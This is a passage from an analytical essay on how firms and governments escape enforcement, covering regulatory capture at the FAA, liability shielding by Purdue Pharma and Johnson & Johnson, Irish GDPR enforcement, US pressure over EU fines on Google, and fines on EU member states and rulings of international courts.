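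This is the strongest evidence here that political power reduces a penalty. The agency was just as likely to look, so the protection came afterwards, when officials decided how to respond to what they had found. The evidence nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, but it doesn't show what the companies or politicians did to get the lower penalties.

Steel, in *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, finds some evidence that companies try to influence enforcement. Using nearly two decades of SEC investigations, he estimates that politically active companies spend about 32% more on lobbying once they are under investigation. They also shift their campaign contributions towards incumbents, party leaders and committee chairs. Steel doesn't test whether the extra spending works, but its timing is hard to explain unless companies expect it to.

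### Boeing and the aviation regulator

Critics often describe the FAA's oversight of Boeing as regulatory capture. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking that new aircraft meet its rules, and since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed these employees itself. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. Political influence could produce this arrangement, but so could a shortage of money or knowledge at the FAA, and these causes have different remedies.

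There is some evidence that the industry influenced the FAA and Congress. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, for instance over how well the 737 MAX's rudder cables could withstand debris from an exploding engine. In October 2018, after lobbying by the industry, Congress had also passed a law that expanded the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers. If influence was the main problem, the solution would be to protect FAA engineers from pressure by their managers, and the managers from pressure by Congress.

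The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An agency without those resources may delegate work it would rather do itself, and a bigger budget would help.

The FAA also depended on Boeing to explain its own aircraft, so money and independence would not have been enough. During development, Boeing changed the software that could push the nose down, letting it move the tail about four times as far and operate at low speeds. A panel of international aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing was testing it properly. The deception behind Boeing's criminal case exploited the same ignorance. Officials who rely on a company for the facts can make the decision it wants without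 wanting to please it.

The further ahead a company is technically, the more its regulator has to rely on what the company says, and the less likely the regulator is to detect a violation. An engineer can compare a conventional hydraulic pump with hundreds of earlier ones, using standards written by people who have seen such pumps fail. A new system has no such history, and the people who understand it best usually work for the company that invented it, often for more than the government pays. The regulator may need the company's help even to know what to ask. Hiring more inspectors won't raise the chance of detection much if they know less than the people they inspect, and a higher fine won't help until somebody has recognised the fault.

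A small company with a technical lead, such as one with a new kind of heart implant, could be harder to supervise than a huge supermarket chain. But large companies can afford more research, so they often have a technical lead too.

In 2020 Congress responded to the crashes with a law that required manufacturers to disclose more safety information and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees do work on its behalf. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began sharing that task with Boeing again for some aircraft, in alternate weeks. If the FAA publishes the results, researchers could compare its inspections with Boeing's, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared bank supervisors.

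### Industries that lost

Stigler's theory does not easily explain what later happened to the industries he used as examples. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. In 1978 Congress voted to end the board's control over routes and fares, although most of the large airlines had opposed the change, and the board closed in 1985. Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980 despite opposition from trucking companies and their drivers' union.

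Governments have also imposed expensive rules on powerful industries. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust fumes by about 90%, and the Environmental Protection Agency later forced oil companies to remove lead from petrol. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation is unwelcome to the industry it covers, but he called it exceptional, citing the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

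The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained such defeats in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). A scandal or a campaigner such as Ralph Nader, who made car safety a national issue in the 1960s, can get voters to care about a problem that costs each of them little. This attention tends to fade after the law passes, but the industry remains interested in how officials apply it. An industry that loses in Congress can therefore recover part of the loss through weak enforcement. The evidence on political connections is strongest for enforcement.

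### Safeguards

Having a second supervisor helps, but how much depends on how the two divide the work and whether banks can predict their visits. State and federal supervisors used to oversee the same banks at the same time, then began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision hadn't changed, and found that after the switch, ratings became more lenient and banks reported fewer bad loans. Rotation is still better than leaving a bank to the softer supervisor alone. But the banks knew roughly when the stricter supervisor would arrive, and some began adjusting their accounts up to six months before. Surprise checks, like those in the Gujarat pollution experiment, leave less time to prepare.

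Several independent enforcers are harder to win over than one. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first and European regulators followed, while the FAA waited until the third day. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that the SEC uncovered only about 7% of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees, journalists and other regulators each uncovered more, so they could still have exposed a company that had captured the SEC.

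Private lawyers who sue companies earn money by winning damages, and few come from the SEC or go back to it. An essay in ProMarket reports that none of the SEC enforcement lawyers its author identified in 2015 had left to bring traditional suits on behalf of investors. The author sees this as a possible sign that the agency's culture leans towards the defence. The lack of movement between the two groups also makes private suits a fairly independent check.

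Longer bans on regulators taking industry jobs are riskier. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban could discourage able people from becoming examiners, and note that the prospect of a good private job may make examiners work harder. At the SEC, a ban might remove one of the lawyers' incentives to win cases.

All these safeguards do more to limit firms' influence over regulators than to help regulators learn what firms know. European regulators accepted the 737 MAX in 2017 largely because the FAA had certified it, and the FAA had relied on Boeing, so the two approvals were not independent checks. Courts can do more because they can force a company to hand over its internal documents, as they did with DuPont, but usually only after people have been hurt.

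## Companies that move out of reach or are shielded by their home government

A company that can't win over its regulator may still be able to lower its expected penalty without changing its conduct. It can put a dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets, register where officials are more lenient, or ask its own government to retaliate against a foreign enforcer.

### Subsidiaries that cannot pay

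Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. This also protects a parent company as a shareholder in its subsidiaries, so a rich corporation can run a hazardous plant through a subsidiary that has few assets to pay damages. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Their estimate doesn't show whether these companies did more harm than larger ones would have.

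The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) provided better evidence. The case concerned the federal law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. Lower courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay for a subsidiary's pollution, and some had held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court gave parents more protection. As FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains, a parent is now liable only if it managed the polluting operations itself or if a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs isn't enough. Parents therefore have a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' decisions about waste.

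The ruling changed the law in the parts of the country where courts had been stricter with parent companies and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare subsidiaries' plants before and after 1998. Toxic emissions rose 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Output didn't explain the rise. The plants invested less in pollution control, and Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, reports that their production-related abatement fell by 15% to 17%.

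The regions could have differed in some other way that happened to matter after 1998, but this is still some of the most direct evidence that corporate groups respond to changes in what they can lose. The effect is fairly small. *Bestfoods* removed only one kind of liability from the parents, and the subsidiaries could still lose their own assets and faced inspections and fines.

A government can limit the problem by requiring money in advance. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or buy similar cover before drilling. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small producers then did less environmental damage and produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Shavell's work on minimum assets would predict these results, including the loss of some small firms.

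### Purdue Pharma's owners

Owners can also take money out of a company before its creditors can claim it. Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction and paid about $600 million. Over the next decade the family withdrew about $11 billion, or roughly 75% of the company's assets, though much of that went on taxes. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, when it faced thousands of lawsuits. The following year it pleaded guilty to federal crimes in a settlement worth $8.3 billion on paper, but the Justice Department gave up most of it so that the company's remaining money could go to other creditors.

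Purdue also chose its bankruptcy court. Some months before filing, it changed its address for legal papers to White Plains, New York, where only one bankruptcy judge sat. This is a form of jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, operate, hold assets or litigate to face weaker rules or a weaker enforcer.

The Sacklers, who hadn't filed for bankruptcy themselves, then offered to pay creditors up to $6 billion if the court would protect them from all civil claims over opioids, including claims by people who hadn't agreed to the deal. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law didn't allow this. The Sacklers raised their offer to as much as $6.5 billion over 15 years, and a judge approved the new plan in November 2025. Creditors who reject the terms can still sue the family.

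The ruling closed a route that other wealthy owners had hoped to use, but it raised the most the Sacklers would pay by only about 8%. Creditors had little leverage because the family had placed much of its money in trusts and abroad, where American courts would have struggled to reach it. The dissenting judges had warned that victims might get nothing if the first deal collapsed, but that did not happen.

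### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

By October 2021, tens of thousands of people had sued Johnson & Johnson, claiming that its talcum powder contained asbestos and gave them cancer, which the company denies. The company was in no danger of running out of money, but that month it used a manoeuvre that lawyers call the Texas two-step. Texas law lets a company split in two and decide which half gets the debts. The talc claims went to a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days.

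To make the arrangement look fair to claimants, the group had promised LTL up to about $61.5 billion. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy in January 2023 because LTL, with access to that much money, wasn't in financial distress. LTL filed again a few hours after its first case formally ended, this time with a smaller promise, and a judge dismissed that case too. In September 2024 another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in Houston with an offer worth about $8 billion. The judge rejected it in March 2025. He found serious problems with how lawyers had collected claimants' votes and held that the plan protected Johnson & Johnson in a way the Purdue ruling didn't permit. The company went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

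Even so, the first two bankruptcies held up most talc trials for most of a 21-month period, while some of the claimants were dying of cancer. At 6% interest, postponing an $8 billion payment for that long is worth almost $800 million to the company.

Courts elsewhere have been more accommodating. The paper company Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos claims into a subsidiary called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. Although Georgia-Pacific remained profitable, the appeals court covering North Carolina refused again in 2025 to end the bankruptcy. A company's prospects therefore depend partly on where its case is heard. Johnson & Johnson's first subsidiary also filed in North Carolina, but a judge moved the case to New Jersey.

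### Choosing a bank regulator

Before 2008, an American bank could change its main regulator by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. Regulators were funded partly by fees from the banks they supervised, so they had a financial reason to please those banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, got about an eighth of its income from one of them, Washington Mutual. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS in March 2007. In May 2008 an OTS official let another lender, IndyMac, backdate $18 million of new capital to make its accounts look healthier. IndyMac failed two months later. Washington Mutual failed in September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

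We can't tell from these failures how much of the damage the choice of regulator caused, since Citigroup and Wachovia had other supervisors and also needed rescuing. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), by Marcelo Rezende, is more informative because it covers many banks. Regulators gave newly arrived banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised, even though the new arrivals were more likely to fail. However, *The Washington Post* counted only about 30 banks, out of several thousand in the country, that had escaped federal enforcement by moving to state supervision between 2000 and early 2009.

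A charter also restricts what a bank can do. A savings bank had to keep most of its assets in housing and consumer loans, so a large commercial bank couldn't simply become one. Banks could escape a regulator by changing charter only because Congress allowed it. In its 2010 financial reform, Congress abolished the OTS and made it much harder for a bank to change charter while under a serious enforcement order.

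### Flags of convenience

Shipowners can choose which country's law applies to their ships, because a ship is subject to the law of the country where it is registered and whose flag it flies. More than 70% of the world's merchant tonnage is registered outside the owner's country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register close to half of the world's tonnage. Countries that sell registration to foreign owners compete on taxes, wages and paperwork, and critics have long called their flags "flags of convenience".

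Shipowners can choose a negligent registry, but their ships still have to enter ports, and the port's country can inspect them whatever flag they fly. European countries began coordinating these inspections in 1982. They publish a ranking of flags by how often inspectors detain a ship because it is too dangerous to leave, inspect ships from the worst flags more often, and can ban repeat offenders. Inspectors now detain about 4% of the ships they visit. The rate is several times higher for the worst flags, while Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registries, have good records. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre describes the result as closer to a race to the middle, because a registry loses customers if its ships can't enter rich countries' ports.

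Port countries can also impose their own rules. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States began phasing in a requirement that tankers visiting its ports have double hulls, whatever their flag. Most of the world adopted a similar rule in 1992. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the average spill in a tanker accident by 62%.

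A coastal country's courts can sometimes punish companies involved in an oil spill even when the ship is registered abroad. The tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in 1999, flew the Maltese flag and belonged to a Maltese company owned by two Liberian companies. French courts convicted the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship and had a lot to lose in France. The maximum fine was only €375,000, but Total and the other defendants also had to pay about €200 million in damages.

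Port inspections don't deter the owner of a ship on its last voyage, because the owner loses nothing if the ship is barred from European ports. EU rules on scrapping ships apply only to ships with EU flags, so an owner can avoid them by selling an old ship to a buyer who re-registers it somewhere like the Comoros or Palau and has it broken up on a beach in South Asia.

### European privacy law through Ireland

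Since 2018, EU privacy law has let most companies deal with one lead regulator, in the country where they have their European headquarters. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is responsible for the biggest cases in Europe, and it initially had few staff. Ireland attracts such companies with low taxes and depends on them for a large share of its tax revenue. It spent years arguing in court that it should not have to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, a case it lost in 2024.

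Other countries' regulators can object to a draft decision, and a board of all the EU's privacy regulators then settles the dispute. This makes it possible to compare two enforcers on the same facts and under almost the same law.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine after the board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
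| Facebook, transfers of data to the US (May 2023) | None | €1,200 million |

In the first two cases, the final fine was between 4.5 and 7.5 times what the Irish regulator had proposed. The table exaggerates the general gap, since other regulators escalate only the cases in which they disagree, and in the advertising case the board added a breach that the Irish draft had left out. Even so, the gap is much larger than the one Agarwal and colleagues found between American bank supervisors. Capture could explain it, but the Irish regulator also has to defend each fine in Irish courts and may have preferred modest ones it was sure to win.

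The board limited what companies gained from choosing Ireland, but it couldn't make the process fast. By early 2026 the Irish regulator had collected only about €20 million of more than €4 billion in fines, mostly because the companies were still appealing. Other countries found ways around the lead regulator. France, for instance, fined Google €150 million in 2022 under a separate law on cookies, which didn't require the French regulator to defer to Ireland's. When the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, it gave enforcement to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so that no company could choose its enforcer through the location of its headquarters.

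### When strict rules spread instead

Strict rules in one large market can spread to other places, although competition for mobile companies might be expected to cause a race to the bottom in which governments keep weakening their rules. *Trading Up* (1995), by David Vogel, describes how carmakers had to meet California's strict exhaust standards to sell cars there, and how other states later adopted those standards. Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that a government's rules spread abroad when it has a large market, the ability and the will to enforce strict rules, and control over something that can't move, such as its consumers. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for the company than keeping a separate standard for that market.

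Companies can often limit a change to the market that requires it. When the EU's Digital Markets Act forced Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple did so only in the EU, because software is easy to vary by country. By contrast, it replaced its own charging socket on iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU rule requiring a common one, because making two kinds of phone is expensive. Companies can also move users out of a law's reach. Just before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, so those users could not rely on the European rules.

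Itzhak Ben-David, Yeejin Jang and colleagues found in *Exporting Pollution* (2021) that multinationals based in countries with strict environmental policies emitted more of their carbon dioxide in countries with weaker ones. Their total emissions were still lower, so moving emissions abroad cancelled only part of what the strict rules achieved.

The race to the bottom is therefore a real tendency, but how far it goes depends on whether the enforcer controls something the company needs. A shipowner can change a ship's flag in days, but the ship must still enter Rotterdam to unload there. A company that wants to sell to Europe's 450 million consumers is in much the same position, so its most powerful means of escaping enforcement is its home government's protection.

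### The European fines on Google

On 5 September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange for online advertisements. It had planned to announce the decision a few days earlier but held it back after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised objections, according to news reports. The EU and the United States had agreed that July to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. President Donald Trump responded to the fine by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States put tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

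The pressure grew in December, when the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including DHL, SAP and Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. By April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had reported talks with the Commission about the DMA "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

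The Commission nevertheless fined Google again on 23 July 2026, this time under the DMA. It imposed €460 million for ranking Google's own services above rivals' in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside the Google Play store. Google had 60 days to end both practices or risk daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).

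Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the search fine, for a breach that lasted 28 months, was 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet. The legal maximum is 10%. The threat of daily penalties was more serious, because at the top rate they would come to about €48 million a day and exceed the search fine in ten days.

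Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day. He predicted that the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A Google spokesman thanked the US government for its engagement.

### Whether the rules target American companies

The US government objects to the EU's technology rules partly on the grounds that they mainly affect American companies. Five of the seven companies the DMA regulates as "gatekeepers" are American, and their products make up nearly all the services it covers, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer complained that the fines on Google add up to over 2%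 of the EU's budget. The fines of September 2025 and July 2026 do come to about 2% of one year's budget. But fines reduce what member states contribute and don't increase what the EU can spend, so the Commission has less to gain from them than Greer's comparison implies.

The Commission replies that the law it is enforcing applies to any company above certain size and user thresholds. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that its duty was to make sure companies fully respect EU law (The Straits Times, *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine*, 2026). Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reports the message from Brussels that its digital law is "not up for negotiation", despite the talks Greer had described. In September the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, played down the differences between the two sides by pointing to the role of American courts (AFP, *Europe, US closer than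 they look on tech rules*, 2026).

American court rulings give the Commission a strong argument that its advertising fine against Google is not an attack on American business. In 2024 and 2025, American judges ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search and parts of the online advertising market. The US Justice Department had brought the cases, and its advertising case concerned much the same conduct as the European fine.

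A list of mostly American companies doesn't prove that the DMA discriminates against them, since most of the largest platforms are American. Better evidence would be a European company of similar size and power that the law leaves alone. The DMA doesn't cover music streaming, where the Swedish company Spotify leads, and critics see this as a sign that the EU chose the categories to spare European companies. That is a reasonable objection to how the EU drafted the law, but it has less bearing on whether Google broke it.

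### What the pressure changed

By early December 2026 the July fines still stood, and no tariff explicitly tied to them seems to have followed. USTR (2026) proposed a tariff on the EU in November, but it came from a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. The proposed rate is 15%, the same as the ceiling agreed in 2025, and a hearing is due on 25 January 2027 (冯, 2026, *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*). Washington has continued to press the EU over the DMA by other means. Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quoted an October Politico report that the United States would not lower tariffs on European steel and various other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement.

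Google began to change its conduct, but slowly. It had to comply with the DMA from March 2024, and the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) records that a year later it had made no further changes to how it treated rivals in search. By July 2026 it was testing new displays for shopping, hotels, flights and sports, and the Commission praised its progress and suggested that daily penalties were unlikely. Google complained that it had to remove features Europeans love. The threat of larger penalties may have done more to change Google's conduct than its fine of 0.13% of turnover, though the Commission may also have welcomed a reason not to escalate.

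Delay is the clearest sign that the pressure worked. The Commission opened its cases on Google's search results, Apple's app store and Meta's advertising model on the same day in March 2024, and under the DMA it should aim to decide within a year. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025 but took another 15 months to reach a decision on Google. Trade talks were going on for much of that time, but the Commission was also discussing changes with Google, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each caused.

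It is harder to tell whether the Commission also reduced the fines. The fines on Apple and Meta were about 0.13% to 0.14% of each company's yearly revenue, almost the same share as Google's search fine. All the DMA fines date from Trump's second term, so there is no earlier one to compare them with. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software, which was more than 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue. The 2025 advertising fine was under 1%, but Alphabet had more than tripled in size by then, and the Commission bases such fines on the sales the offence affected.

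The recorded reductions in fines came from the EU's own judges. They cut Google's Android fine by 5%, to €4.125 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld that amount on 2 July 2026, during the dispute with Washington. EU judges also annulled a separate €1.49 billion fine on Google in 2024.

The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on them would add about €5 billion a year in duties, six times the July fines. American importers would pay the duties at first, but European exporters would lose sales. A home government can therefore retaliate by deliberately harming industries that had nothing to do with the offence.

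Weaker governments have had less success in protecting their companies from the United States. President François Hollande of France wrote to Barack Obama in 2014 to object to the penalties facing BNP Paribas, but the bank still had to plead guilty. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to American officials in 2012 about the treatment of British banks, according to the House committee staff's report on HSBC. HSBC avoided a conviction, but the officials already feared that one could harm the financial system, so his letter may have made no difference.

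Canada gave way to American pressure over its new tax on large digital companies. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025. Two days later, the night before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal it. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, while only about a fifth of what the EU exports outside the bloc goes there.

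## Court rulings and fines against governments

Canada repealed its tax because its exporters had so much to lose in the American market. Courts rarely have that kind of leverage over a government. A judge can order a government to pay damages, but the money comes from taxpayers. A judge can also order it to change a policy, but must rely on the government's own officials to carry out the order.

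### Suing the government at home

English courts long held that nobody could sue the Crown without its consent. Many countries have some version of this doctrine, called sovereign immunity, and most have relaxed it. In 1946 the US Congress let people sue the federal government over its employees' negligence, and Britain made a similar change in 1947. The American law still excludes policy decisions, so a cyclist hit by a postal van can sue, but a family that falls ill after the government cuts food inspections usually can't. US cities have no sovereign immunity when sued for violating the Constitution, but since 1978 victims have had to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation.

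Even where the law allows a suit, damages may not deter governments. Levinson (2000) argues in *Making Government Pay* that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. A company that pays $5 million in damages has $5 million less profit, but a mayor neither keeps a city's surplus nor covers its losses. Suppose a city of a million taxpayers has an aggressive policing policy that costs $5 million a year in damages, or $5 per taxpayer. If most voters like the policy, the mayor will probably keep it. Damages might even protect the policy, because compensated victims have less reason to campaign against it.

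One reply is that damages do hurt officials politically, since money that a city spends on judgments can't pay for parks or teachers. This is more convincing when the budget is tight and the damages are large than when they come to $5 per taxpayer. Myriam Gilles's *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (2001) argues that lawsuits also uncover misconduct that officials would have kept quiet, so they can embarrass a city government even when the damages are small relative to its budget.

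Both replies accept that officials respond mainly to politics. Stephenson (2008) suggests in *The Price of Public Action* that judges can use this by making constitutionally doubtful policies harder to enact. A court might uphold such a policy only if the legislature has explicitly approved it. A government will take that trouble only if it values the policy, so the judges needn't work out how valuable it is. This could restrain a legislature, but it would do little to stop an officer from beating a suspect.

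Police officers can be made to pay damages personally in civil rights cases, and the US Supreme Court has long assumed that they do. Schwartz (2014) tested that assumption in *Police Indemnification*, with data from 44 of the largest American police forces and 37 smaller ones. Governments paid 99.98% of the money victims received, according to SCOTUSblog, and they often paid even where a law or policy forbade it. In the large forces, officers paid $171,300 of the $735 million awarded in 9,225 cases between 2006 and 2011, according to The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases*.

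Only about 40 officers in the large forces paid anything. New York accounted for 34 of these cases, with a median payment of $2,125. Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014) mentions only one New York officer who paid a settlement in full. He paid $16,500 after his dog attacked someone while he was off duty. Cities thus protect their officers from damages even more thoroughly than companies protect their managers from fines.

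Even when damages come out of a police force's budget, the force often has no less to spend on other things. Schwartz found in a later article, *How Governments Pay* (2016), that many forces contribute to damages, but often with money that the city has set aside for the purpose.

Small cities buy liability insurance. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) describes how insurers demand better training and policies, and raise premiums for cities that keep losing cases. Maywood, a small city in California, closed its police department in 2010 after it lost its insurance. The largest cities mostly pay claims themselves, so they have no insurer pressing them to change. Liability therefore puts more pressure on small cities than on large ones, although neither the officers nor the mayor pays in either case.

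### Fines on members of the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice can fine a member state for disobeying it. The European Commission usually has to win twice. It first obtains a ruling that the country has broken EU law and then, if the country doesn't comply, returns to ask for a lump sum, a daily payment or both. The Commission calculates the daily payment it asks for as

basic rate × seriousness × duration × ability to pay.

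Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, the daily penalty was a basic rate of €3,000 multiplied by a score for seriousness (1 to 20), a score for duration (1 to 3) and an ability-to-pay factor based on the country's GDP and population. A breach scoring 10 for seriousness and 2 for duration would cost a country with a factor of 1 €60,000 a day, or about €22 million a year. A country with a factor of 4 would pay four times as much. Lund and Sarin's figures on repeat offenders suggest that penalties on companies often lack this adjustment for size.

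The EU Court of Justice can impose a different amount from the one the European Commission requests. In its case against Hungary over the treatment of asylum seekers, the Commission asked for about €16,000 a day, and in June 2024 the court imposed €1 million a day plus a lump sum of €200 million. The court can also attach daily payments to an urgent order while a case is in progress, as it did or threatened to do in three disputes with Poland.

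| Case | Penalty | Total due | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, logging in the Białowieża Forest (2017) | Threat of at least €100,000 a day | Nothing | Poland stopped most of the logging |
| Poland, Turów coal mine (2021) | €500,000 a day | About €68 million | Poland paid the Czech Republic €45 million to settle; the mine stayed open |
| Poland, punishment of judges (2021) | €1 million a day, later €500,000 | About €556 million | Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber but kept other disputed rules |
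| Hungary, asylum (2024) | €200 million plus €1 million a day | €565 million in the first year | Hungary kept its asylum rules throughout that year |

Neither government paid voluntarily, so the Commission deducted the penalties from EU funds it owed the two countries. Few enforcers can collect from a state so easily. The EU's General Court upheld the Turów deductions in 2024.

Collecting the fine was not enough to make Hungary comply. At €1 million a day, the fine adds up over a year to less than 0.2% of Hungary's GDP, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had built much of his popularity on refusing asylum seekers. In Levinson's terms, complying would have done him more political harm than the fine did.

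The EU had more leverage when it withheld subsidies, because the sums were far larger. It made about €35 billion of pandemic recovery money for Poland conditional on court reforms. Poland abolished the disciplinary chamber in 2022, but the Commission released most of the money only in 2024, after voters had replaced the government. The change of government makes it hard to tell how much withholding the money mattered, though it may have influenced some voters.

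Hungary also passed judicial reforms in 2023 to unlock about €10 billion. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions and released the money in December, the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to block their decisions on Ukraine. Critics thought Orbán had traded his veto for the money, and the EU's need for his cooperation did give the Commission a reason to be lenient.

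These fines sometimes make large countries comply too. In 1991 the court ruled that France was letting its fishermen land undersized fish. France did too little to stop this, and in 2005 the court imposed a lump sum of €20 million, plus €57.8 million for every six months of further delay. France paid the €57.8 million once and then tightened its controls, some 15 years after the original ruling.

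### The deficit rules

The outcome was quite different when national finance ministers had to decide on the penalty. EU rules tell members to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, a euro country that persistently ignored this could have to make an interest-free deposit of

0.2% of GDP + one-tenth of the excess over 3%,

up to 0.5% of GDP, which would become a fine after two years. France's deficit was about 4.1% of GDP in 2003, so its deposit would have been 0.31% of GDP, or roughly €5 billion.

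In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to take the last step before sanctions against France and Germany. The ministers refused and suspended both procedures. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but held that nobody could force the ministers to adopt the Commission's proposals. In 2005 governments loosened the rules.

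A later reform made sanctions easier to impose by requiring ministers to vote them down instead of approving them, but it didn't make anyone more willing to impose them. In 2016 Spain and Portugal faced fines for excessive deficits, and the Commission proposed setting both at zero. That year a journalist asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why France had received so much leeway, and he replied, "because it is France". Size helped France, but smaller countries also avoided fines. Ministers have little reason to set a precedent for fining governments when their own may exceed the limit one day.

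### Courts without police

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, cannot withhold subsidies from states that disobey it. Its judgments are binding, but the UN Security Council, which can enforce them, has never done so. Even so, Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams found in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that states had complied with about two-thirds of its judgments. Compliance was much more common when both governments had agreed to bring the dispute to court than when one had sued the other against its will. Governments that go to court together mostly want a settlement, so their compliance isn't strong evidence that the court can restrain governments.

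*Nicaragua v. United States* is the classic case of a powerful state losing at the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua sued in 1984 because the United States was arming rebels, the contras, and had helped to mine its harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, and stopped taking part. In June 1986 the judges ruled that it had broken international law and owed compensation. That autumn Congress approved another $100 million for the contras, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A new Nicaraguan government that wanted good relations with Washington dropped the claim in 1991.

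In 2016, an arbitration tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. The Philippines had brought the case under a treaty that both countries had joined. China refused to take part and called the ruling null and void. The Philippines' new president, Rodrigo Duterte, chose not to press the ruling, in the hope of Chinese investment. China has kept the military bases it built on artificial islands there, and its coastguard has since used water cannon on Philippine boats.

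But some strong states do obey. Nigeria has about eight times the population of Cameroon, and its troops occupied much of the Bakassi peninsula, which may hold oil. The ICJ awarded the peninsula to Cameroon in 2002. Nigeria objected, but after UN mediation it withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover two years later. In the Nicaraguan and Chinese cases, the United States and China also thought their security was at stake, so we can't tell how much they defied the rulings because they were strong and how much because the issues were vital to them. A weak state with as much at stake might have defied the ruling too, though it would have found it harder to keep doing so.

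### Trade rulings and the right to retaliate

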